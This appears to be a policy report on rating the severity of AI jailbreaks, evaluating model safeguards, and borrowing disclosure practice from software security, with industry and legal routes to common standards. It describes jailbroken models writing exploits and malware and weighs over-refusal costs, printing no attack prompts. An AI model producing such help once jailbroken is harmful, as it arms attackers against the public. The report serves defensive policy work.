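Suppose, for simplicity, that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret, difficult jailbreak that produces expert-level attacks on a few targets might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A well-known trick that gives novices slight help with many tasks might score 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. Most security teams would probably worry more about the secret jailbreak. Graders can correct its rating because they have discretion to raise levels.

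The ban on lowering a level stops a company from arguing for a lower rating after the calculation, but the company can still dispute the scores that go into it. Capability gain is the score most worth disputing, because if a company gets the well-known trick's capability gain reduced from 1 to 0, the total of 12 no longer counts and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

A jailbreak scores higher on discoverability if the researcher posts it online than if they report it privately. The higher score correctly reflects the greater danger, but a company that pays bounties by severity should leave this axis out, because otherwise it would pay researchers more for posting jailbreaks publicly.

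### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, and so is the jailbreak's level, because every security scanner already detects it.

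The example also shows why graders need some discretion. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 on breadth, so its total might have been modest even though Log4Shell was one of the worst software flaws of the decade. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level, a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, would apply here.

The scale would probably have rated Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 as CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do what the jailbroken model did. Officials might have disputed the rating, but the dispute would at least have been about whether Anthropic had run its comparison properly.

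### CNAS's axes and a worked comparison

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It wrote them to help US officials decide how strongly to respond to a jailbreak, and they apply to any kind of misuse. *Universality* is the range of requests the jailbreak works on. *Depth* is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, compared with what people can already get. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

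To compare the two scales, suppose a red team spends a week finding a prompt that makes a hosted model write working exploits for several common types of website flaw. The prompt usually works on the first try, but only in a single exchange. No other available model will write these exploits, and the red team has told only the developer. A grader might rate the jailbreak like this, again with scores from 0 to 4:

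| Question | Anthropic's axis | Score | CNAS's axis | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | 3 | Unlocks | High |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | 2 | Universality | Middle (many requests, one domain) |
| Does it work in long agent tasks? | None | | Depth | Lowest (single exchange) |
| How easy is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | 3 | None | |
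| Who can get the method? | Discoverability | 0 | Diffusion | Lowest (one skilled team) |

Anthropic's total is 8 out of 16. CNAS doesn't combine its axes, so an official would see one high rating and two at the bottom and would have to decide how much each matters. If someone posted the prompt online, the ratings on both scales would change immediately, with Anthropic's total rising to 12.

Depth is the most useful rating CNAS adds. A jailbreak that works throughout an agent's task could let one person run an intrusion that would otherwise take a team, and Anthropic's scale would reflect this only indirectly, through the other scores. But a low depth rating may not last, since UK AISI first jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges and extended the method to agent work within days.

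Neither scale has an axis for where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a very different problem in a customer service chatbot than in a model with access to a company's live systems. A developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the ratings themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on November 10 that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum's system probably grew out of that draft. The Forum may have dropped the remaining axis, discoverability, made it part of ease of deployment, or kept it as a factor too minor for a headline.

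The Forum's backing matters more than these differences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic did not name OpenAI or Meta among the partners for its draft. Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer has a seat on the board, so most of the companies whose models FAR.AI and others have found easiest to jailbreak are outside the group.

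A proposal from an industry body doesn't bind even its members. In September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed issue briefs, technical reports and comments to governments, all of which are advice. The rating system would become binding only if companies wrote it into their own policies or contracts, or if a government required it.

Resilient Cyber doubts that companies should own a scale that rates their own products, and would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, with founding members from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, NIST and the National Security Agency. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member and so has a stake in who owns the scale, but the concern is reasonable. A scale will settle the disputes over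 severity that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe only if different graders reach similar scores. The companies could test this by having several teams separately rate the same twenty jailbreaks.

### How a careless rival lowers the rating

Capability gain depends on what else an attacker could use, including other companies' models. Under Anthropic's June 30 outline, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, a jailbreak scores low if widely available tools can do the same, "including other, weaker AI models". A company with poor safeguards can therefore lower the severity rating of flaws in other companies' models.

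Suppose ordinary hacking tools give an attacker a capability of 3 out of 10, a company's well-guarded model has a capability of 8, and someone finds a jailbreak for that model. If no other model will help, the jailbreak adds 5 points. If a rival sells a model with a capability of 7 and no working safeguards, the jailbreak adds only 1.

Rating each jailbreak by what it adds can make one large, shared problem look like two harmless flaws. Suppose two careless companies are the only suppliers, and each sells a model with a capability of 7 that anyone can jailbreak. Fixing one model would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other, so each company can truthfully report that its own jailbreak adds zero. Yet if both companies fixed their models, attackers' capability would fall from 7 to 3.

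This could easily happen in practice. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by the data company Scale AI on 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two stayed below 1%. A grader who treats everything the open-weight model will answer as already available could rate many jailbreaks of the best two models as adding little. That would sometimes be a mistake, because the open-weight model can give a violating answer that is worse than the stronger model's.

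The baseline also affects what Anthropic tries to block. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for the model to find and fix those that they can. That is sensible for finding flaws, which mostly helps defenders. Anthropic has an absolute rule against ransomware and other malware, which the classifiers should block whatever other models do. The severity scale doesn't make this distinction, so a jailbreak that made Fable 5 write ransomware could break that rule and still be rated CJS-0 if a rival's model wrote equally good ransomware on request.

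### Why a rating should still track added harm

There is a good case for Anthropic's approach. Fixing a jailbreak takes staff time and usually makes the filters block more legitimate work. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the fix adds almost no safety. A developer with ten open reports should start with those that give attackers something new, and a government considering taking a model off the market should want to know whether doing so would stop anyone.

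But the rating can fall for two different reasons. Log4Shell became less dangerous because defenders learned to detect and repair it. A rival's carelessness can also lower the rating, but it repairs nothing and gives attackers a second source, so the public is less safe even though each flaw looks less serious. A scale that treats both changes alike is suitable for deciding what to fix this week, but not for judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

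FAR.AI's Minimal Standard also compares companies with one another, but with the opposite effect, because the most careful companies show what the rest could do.

### Possible repairs

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a certain date, so that a rival's later carelessness doesn't change it. OpenAI did this when it compared its models with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which considered assessments of whole models, found that a static baseline is clear and consistent but could hold a developer back if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, while a moving one may allow gradual "risk creep". The Forum left the question open. A fixed baseline has a further problem for jailbreaks, because if the date were November 2021, finding Log4Shell would always count as a serious capability, even though the vulnerability is now public.

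A better version would update the baseline every year but leave out other companies' hosted models. Scanners would count, so the rating for help with Log4Shell would still drop to zero, but a competitor's poor filter would not lower any rating. Open-weight models are harder to classify. Nobody can recall them, so they resemble public tools more than hosted models, which their developers can fix quickly. Leaving them out would eventually produce high ratings for help that anyone can get from a downloaded model. An open-weight model could reasonably be added to the baseline once graders have confirmed that it can do the task.

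Another repair is to rate a jailbreak once for all the models it works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* comes closest to this. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI models, calculates its score as

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3F)

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, T the share of test subjects that the method can be adapted to, and F the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's own example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. If it worked on every vendor and every model, it would score 8.4. More weak models therefore raise the score, whereas on Anthropic's scale they can lower it. But nothing in the formula measures how much harm the answers could do, so it can't replace capability gain.

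A grader could combine the two ideas by finding every model that the jailbreak works on, then estimating how much capability attackers would lose if their developers all fixed it. In the example of the two careless companies, a shared jailbreak would add 4 points instead of zero. CNAS wants the government to test each new jailbreak on models across the industry, which would supply the necessary data. This approach fails if the two models are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, or if one of them answers without a jailbreak.

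The most practical solution is probably to publish two ratings, one for the gain over ordinary tools and one for the gain over everything available, including rival models with weak safeguards. The jailbreak of the well-guarded model would then rate 5 on the first and 1 on the second. Its developer could see from the 1 that the fix isn't urgent by itself. Regulators and customers could see from the gap of 4 that another company's model is the larger problem, and would have a reason to find out which company's it is.

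### Judging the whole system

Severity ratings apply only to jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so judging the safeguards themselves requires a different kind of framework.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written before the institute was renamed in February 2025, sets out a five-step process. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. It gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence, and would like developers to publish the final justification, redacted if necessary. It also supplies a template of questions to answer.

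The institute's list covers more kinds of safeguards than most tests do. *System safeguards* stop a user from getting harmful help, *access safeguards* keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other two working over time. Even a developer that adopts the whole process sets its own requirements. One company might require its safeguards to stop a skilled team working for a month, another might require them to stop only a casual amateur, and both could pass. If both filled in the same template, readers could at least see the difference.

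GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is more specific about what developers should report. It makes seven recommendations:

- The first two would make companies comparable. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk and with the rate of needless refusals, and would report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model then performs.
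- The third would have them report on each major version of a service separately.
- The fourth and fifth deal with change. Developers would specify how safeguards get stronger as a model becomes more helpful to an attacker, and how they reassess them after new findings.
- The last two would protect legitimate science, through special access for vetted researchers and extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes its restrictions.

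### What companies could adopt now

Shared benchmarks already exist, such as those from Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis. Companies would only have to agree on which tests to report every time, including when the results are bad.

SecureBio's BioTIER could supply the line between acceptable and dangerous biology questions. OpenAI's published results show why GovAI wants both error rates. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra refused more of the requests it should refuse, but also more of the harmless ones. Suppose a million biology questions include 100 dangerous ones, and each model refuses both kinds at its BioTIER rates. Astra would refuse about 17 more dangerous questions than Sol, and about 37,000 more harmless ones. Real users' questions are probably easier to classify than SecureBio's, so the actual number of extra harmless refusals should be lower. Whether those refusals are justified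 depends on how much harm the 17 answers could do. BioTIER can't settle that, but it gives companies and critics the same numbers to argue about.

Separate reports for each version of a service would also be easy to start. A single score for the model behind both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, would not describe either product. Special access for researchers is harder because someone has to check who they are. Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing and other high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit that work to trusted users.

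Measures of how easily someone can bypass safeguards exist too, but companies haven't settled on one. FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars, and UK AISI often reports expert hours. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score in normal use and its score under attack. A small gap can be misleading, because a model that falls 5 points from 60% to 55% is far less safe than one that falls 19 points from 99% to 80%. Companies should report the score under attack as well as the gap. Dollars and hours are more useful for a standard because they can be compared with the money and time a particular kind of attacker is likely to have.

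### What still has no measure

GovAI's fourth recommendation, to require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, needs a unit of helpfulness that doesn't exist yet. The unit has to be fine enough to distinguish two models in the same risk category. The usual method is to compare how well people perform a task with and without the model, which is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. Measurement is no easier for cyber risks, where the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that the Forum's members find it challenging to set and evaluate thresholds, even though each has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

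Account checks and monitoring after release are also largely unmeasured. GovAI notes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards. For other safeguards, Clymer and colleagues suggested timing how long a banned user takes to open a new account. A similar test could plant fake attackers among a service's users and count how many the company catches and how quickly.

GovAI would eventually combine all these results into "safeguard levels", each meant to be adequate against certain kinds of attacker. As with stacked filters, the failure rates of the layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if account checks stop 90% of would-be attackers, the model's safeguards stop 90% of the rest, and monitoring catches half of those who remain before they do any harm, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 200, succeeds. The percentages also differ between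 attackers. An identity check may discourage a lone extremist but do nothing against a state agency with a supply of real passports, so a single level for everyone would overstate the protection against the most capable groups.

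## What software security shows about disclosure and standards

Most proposals for reporting jailbreaks borrow from the way researchers report software flaws, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call that system the standard AI should reach for. In software, there is fairly good evidence that disclosure makes a company fix a particular flaw sooner. Disclosure has also led whole industries to adopt common rules, but mostly where somebody had the power to enforce them.

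### Disclosure and the speed of patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to estimate how the chance of a patch changes once a flaw becomes public. Disclosure made a vendor (the maker of the software) nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of patching a secret flaw each day would take 100 days on average, and one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, so who discloses a flaw also seems to matter.

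The effect of public disclosure is hard to isolate because the flaws made public weren't chosen at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analyzed data from the study and found that, before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer. The blog attributes this to the most dangerous flaws, which people tend to report privately and vendors fix first. After adjusting for severity, it concluded that vendors patched privately reported flaws about 35% more slowly. But in the type of model it used, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, so the blog appears to have read its result backward. This rough re-analysis doesn't refute the published study, but it shows how much the answer depends on the adjustments.

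### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, gives nearly every vendor 90 days to release a fix, or up to 104 if the vendor commits to a release within that time. If there is no fix by then, the team publishes the details anyway. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the timing for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes during that period took over six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws.

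As of July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. Changes like these help users no matter who reports the next flaw.

Most of the improvement seems to have come early. Of the first 154 flaws that vendors fixed, they fixed 85% within 90 days, according to Google (2015). The rate was about the same from February 2015 to July 2025, when they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 within 90 days. The team's higher success rate includes fixes that arrived during the 14-day grace period.

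Schoen (2022) found that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Part of this fall came from changes in which vendors the team investigated. For the four vendors with separate figures (Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux), the average would have fallen only from 68 days to 62 if each had received the same share of reports in both years. In 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days before publishing even when a fix came sooner, partly to encourage faster patches, but Willis (2021) saw no significant change in how long vendors took.

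Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, shows that by November 3, 2026, vendors had closed 57 of that year's reports after an average of 48 days, 54 of them within 90 days. Six more reports were overdue, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products. The two oldest had been open for 231 days. A deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a fix, even when the team setting it works for the company that makes the product.

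Project Zero has no control group, and its reports get unusual attention. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may act faster because they know the team will publish. The team also understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower handling of other researchers' reports.

### Publication also helps attackers

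*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers published immediately with flaws that they first disclosed to a limited group. Immediate publication led to earlier attacks that reached more of the potential targets, but the attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. In an LSE article based on 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, Mitra and Ransbotham wrote that publication probably also made defenders act faster. Publication increased the spread of attacks most when defenders had many other flaws to deal with.

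Even a patch can cause attacks, because attackers study it to find the flaw it repairs. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

Attackers can exploit a flaw while it is still secret. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that began before anyone had disclosed the flaw. They identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had been exploiting for 312 days on average. Most of these attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. Disclosure therefore exposed many more people until they installed the patch, which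 is the main reason for an embargo. The main reason to end the embargo after a reasonable time is that secret flaws harmed a few selected targets for a long time.

### A forged certificate in 2008

None of these studies measured whether disclosure produces common standards. The history of web certificates is better evidence on that question. Companies called certificate authorities sign these digital documents, which prove a website's identity. Each browser comes with a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list could vouch for any website, so one careless authority could put every website at risk.

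An authority signs a short fingerprint of the certificate, which a program called a hash function calculates from the full text. The signature is safe only if nobody can construct a collision, meaning two texts with the same fingerprint. Researchers found weaknesses in one hash function, MD5, in 1993 and produced collisions in 2004. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) used a collision to forge a certificate that gave them the powers of an authority. They requested an ordinary certificate from RapidSSL, a brand of the company VeriSign, and designed the request so that the certificate's fingerprint would match that of the forged one. RapidSSL's signature was therefore valid for both, so they could impersonate any website.

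Most certificate authorities had already abandoned MD5. A mailing-list post by Finney (2008), also titled *MD5 considered harmful today*, listed six that the team had found still using it. Of the 30,000 certificates the team collected, about 9,000 used MD5, and 97% of those came from RapidSSL. VeriSign said it had planned to phase out MD5 by the end of January 2009, according to SC Magazine's *VeriSign switches to new hash function to secure SSL certs*. In a statement relayed by Koontz (2008) in *Steve Bellovin on the MD5 Collision attacks, more on Wired*, the company said such changes take a long time. But it stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL four hours after the demonstration, according to IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*.

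The demonstration therefore led the last important user of MD5 to drop it about a month earlier than planned, or more if the plan would have slipped. Most of the industry was already following the rule against MD5, so the demonstration didn't create it. VeriSign complained that nobody had warned it, although the team withheld details of its method until March 2009 to give the certificate authorities time.

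Not everyone who needed the lesson learned it, either. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. Microsoft had still been using MD5 in a licensing system unrelated to websites.

### The breaches of 2011 and the end of SHA-1

In March 2011 an intruder used an account at a partner of Comodo, a large certificate authority, to issue nine fraudulent certificates for sites including Google and Skype. That summer, someone broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued more than 500. Attackers used one of these to spy on the Google traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers kept Comodo on their lists of trusted authorities but removed DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

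That November the CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers negotiate, adopted the Baseline Requirements, the first minimum rules for all publicly trusted authorities. The Forum had already published a draft for comment in April, before the DigiNotar breach, so that breach did not start the effort. The breaches probably did make the rules harder to oppose and easier to enforce. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, added the rules to its conditions for authorities in 2013.

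The MD5 demonstration had a more direct effect. Sotirov and colleagues had suggested random serial numbers as a stopgap, because their attack depended on predicting what the certificate would contain. The Baseline Requirements recommended unpredictable serial numbers from the first version and made them mandatory in 2016. The breaches also led to a new standard, Certificate Transparency. Google engineers designed it as a system of public logs where website owners can spot certificates they never asked for. Since 2018, Chrome has required newly issued certificates to comply with it.

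The replacement of SHA-1, the hash function VeriSign adopted after MD5, was more orderly. Researchers found weaknesses in SHA-1 in 2005. Microsoft announced in 2013 that it would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017, Chrome began showing warnings about them in 2014, and the Forum banned new ones starting in January 2016. Chrome dropped support for SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a month before Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first full collision.

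An earlier disclosure did more to keep this plan on schedule. In October 2015 the CA/Browser Forum was considering a proposal, backed by the certificate authority Symantec, to allow new SHA-1 certificates for another year. Stevens, who had worked on the MD5 attack, and two colleagues then published a partial attack on SHA-1. They estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, far less than experts had expected, and the backers withdrew the proposal.

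Researchers could show that a deadline was too late, but only browser makers could enforce one on the certificate authorities. A certificate that browsers reject is useless, and a website can quickly buy another elsewhere, so a browser maker can exclude an authority without disrupting websites for long. In 2017, after repeated failures at Symantec, one of the largest authorities, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in its certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

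### CERT/CC, CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Software's other shared institutions grew out of coordination problems. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted thousands of machines, and the people fighting it had no central point of contact. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency founded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Since 2000, the center's default policy has been to publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch exists.

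CVE numbers followed in 1999. Security tools from different companies used different names for the same flaw, so customers couldn't tell whether two warnings were about the same one. MITRE began giving each publicly known flaw a single number, starting with 321 entries. CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score, came out of work for a US government advisory council and appeared in 2005. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it.

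CVE and CVSS don't oblige a vendor to fix anything, but other organizations have built requirements on them. Under the payment card industry's rules, for example, a merchant generally fails an external security scan if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. A jailbreak scale could become binding in the same way, even if its designers had no power over developers.

A jailbreak scale could also inherit the weaknesses of CVSS. CXSecurity's *MD5 Considered Harmful Today* (2009) gave the forged-certificate attack a score of 5 out of 10, although the attack let attackers impersonate any secure website. It rated the effect on confidentiality as "none" and on integrity as "partial", which misses the damage to everything that relied on certificates. A jailbreak scale could have a similar flaw if it rated a model's individual answers but not what an attacker could do by combining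 them.

*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, objects that the CVSS formula converts ranked labels such as "low" and "high" into numbers without justifying the distances between them. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks also adds up scores from separate axes, so it needs evidence that a point on one axis is worth about as much as a point on another.

People also apply CVSS inconsistently. Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 59 users to rate flaws they had rated in an earlier survey, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. Jailbreak graders would probably do no better at first, since they also have to judge whether an answer about a pathogen or an exploit would really help someone.

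### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A company that hosts its own model can update a filter for everyone at once, without showing attackers what has changed, which gives it a large advantage over a software vendor. In Schoen's figures for three web browsers, developers took an average of nine days to write a fix and make the code public, but the fix took another 37 days to reach a release, and users then still had to install it. Willis (2025) describes an even longer chain for components such as phone chips, because the phone's maker must also pass on the component maker's fix. If a filter can stop a jailbreak, the embargo on it could therefore be much shorter than 90 days.

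A jailbreak fix is harder to confirm than a software patch. A patch usually corrects an identifiable mistake in the code, and the person who reported the flaw can check it, while a blocked jailbreak may still work in a slightly different form. The difference is one of degree, since software flaws also come back. In the first half of 2022, attackers were found exploiting 18 flaws before a patch existed, and Project Zero judged at least nine of them to be variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

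Most software patches barely affect legitimate users, but a stricter AI filter also blocks some harmless requests, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 did. The closest parallel in software is Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processor design, because some of the defenses against it slowed computers down. Sinha and colleagues describe Spectre as generally unpatchable and say the industry responds to such problems by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to develop, and adding further layers of defense. AI developers do much the same. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days for Spectre and the related flaw Meltdown, one of ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases. Jailbreaks that expose a deep weakness might need such exceptions much more often.

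Spectre also affected several companies at once, as many jailbreaks do. When a software flaw affects many products, the cause is often a shared component, and its maintainer can write one patch for everyone. Four companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak have no common supplier to fix it, so each has to develop and test its own defense. The proposed clearinghouse would notify them all together, but Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties. In its experience, sharing under embargo led to a higher risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A clearinghouse would have to manage these problems better while handling material that may be more dangerous.

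A disclosure deadline works because the researcher is prepared to publish the flaw if it isn't fixed in time, but threatening to publish a jailbreak is harder to justify. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws helps attackers very little, because it typically reveals only one part of an attack and the rest takes considerable skill. A jailbreak prompt, however, may work as soon as someone pastes it into a chat window.

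Announcing that a report exists, without giving technical details, puts milder pressure on a vendor. Since July 2025, Project Zero has done this within about a week of each report, naming only the vendor, the product, the report date and the disclosure deadline. A similar list for jailbreaks could show that a company had left a serious report unresolved for six months, without revealing the method. It might still encourage attackers to look for the weakness, but independent test results already do that.

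The pressure may also be weaker because most of the likely victims of a jailbreak are not the company's customers. An unpatched flaw in a phone, by contrast, endangers its owner, who can complain or buy another brand.

Disclosure helps least with open-weight models. The owner of an old phone can install a patch, but nobody who wants to misuse a downloaded model will install better safeguards. At best, the developer responds to a published jailbreak by fixing the weakness in its next release, which DeepSeek failed to do with V4-Pro.

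### What AI has and what it lacks

The certificate cases suggest that a disclosure is most likely to lead to a common standard when several conditions hold, and AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | Web certificates | AI safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled outsiders keep finding better attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone can check who complies | Yes, the certificate names its hash function | Partly, because testers use different attacks and thresholds |
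| A better defense is available | Yes, and most authorities had adopted it | Partly, since the strongest defenses still fall to experts and block some legitimate work |
| Those who must comply meet with those who can enforce | Yes, in the CA/Browser Forum | No, the Frontier Model Forum represents developers and leaves out SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies |
| Someone can exclude a company that fails | Yes, the browser makers | Not routinely |

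Developers and testers could come closer to meeting the second condition by agreeing on a test. The lack of an enforcer is harder to fix, because most large developers sell access to their models directly. Cloud companies can refuse to carry another developer's model, but they can't stop that developer from selling it on its own website. The US government acted as a gatekeeper when it forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, but it had published no rule that Anthropic could have met beforehand or that applied equally to its competitors.

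Certificate authorities knew what the browser makers required and when, and they had years to prepare for the end of SHA-1. They also couldn't reach users unless browsers accepted their certificates. By contrast, people who have already downloaded an open-weight model can run it without anyone's approval.

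## Company agreements, purchasing and law

Browser makers controlled access to users, so they could hold certificate authorities to common rules. An industry body, a large customer or a government might enforce common rules for AI safeguards, but only if it can reach the developers whose models are easiest to misuse. Of the four hosted models FAR.AI tested in July, SpaceXAI's was the easiest to jailbreak, and DeepSeek's open-weight model was easier still. Most existing agreements and laws leave out at least one of these two companies.

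| Route | Binding? | Covers SpaceXAI? | Covers DeepSeek? | Role of reported jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | No | No | No | Members may share them |
| White House accord | No | Yes | No | None stated |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is, the Code is voluntary | Yes | The Act does, if the model is capable enough and available in the EU | Some, through outside evaluators |
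| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Little until someone is harmed |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Probably not | Little until someone is harmed |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Not on developers | Through a separate testing agreement | No | Unclear |
| Bills in Congress | Not yet law | Probably | Unclear | Up to a future regulator |
| China's rules for public AI services | Yes | No | Its chatbot, but not copies downloaded abroad | None |

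### What Forum members share

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreed in March 2025 to share safety information that competitors would usually keep to themselves. Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) take part. The agreement covers jailbreaks and other flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to *FMF Information Sharing*. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member can sign and still keep a jailbreak secret.

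There is some evidence that members use the agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged material including "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. The Forum had also used this material to write guidance on how models should answer requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and to build datasets for testing this. Private findings can therefore inform common practice, at least among members.

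But the Forum published no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members share every serious jailbreak or a handful a year. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the companies use the agreement. A good first step would be to publish the number of jailbreaks shared and how long each member took to block them, which would reveal nothing about the methods.

The most specific public example of sharing concerns a different problem, distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging ways to detect it in April 2026, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Distillation is partly a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole pointed out. It also costs all three companies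 money, which gives them a stronger reason to cooperate than a jailbreak of one company's model does.

Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer is a member of the Forum. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. It could begin by sending SpaceXAI any jailbreak that works on Grok, which would help the public even if SpaceXAI shared nothing in return.

### Promises that depend on competitors

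The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do. These promises concern halting development rather than preventing misuse, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse have improved a great deal in recent years. Still, minimum safeguards that rest on separate company policies could be weakened in the same way, because a company can rewrite its policy when keeping it becomes expensive.

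The developers with the weakest safeguards had promised less to begin with. The institute found that xAI had no procedure linking breaches of its risk thresholds to release decisions, and that DeepSeek had not published a safety framework.

Companies also distrust each other. At FAR.AI's workshop, developers resisted giving even a yes-or-no notice, with no details of the method, about whether they were training models whose reasoning people can't read. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that a third party will probably have to handle such exchanges. Jailbreak reports reveal a weakness but little about a company's research plans, which may be why Forum members have been willing to share some of them.

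### A self-regulator and a White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger industry body. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

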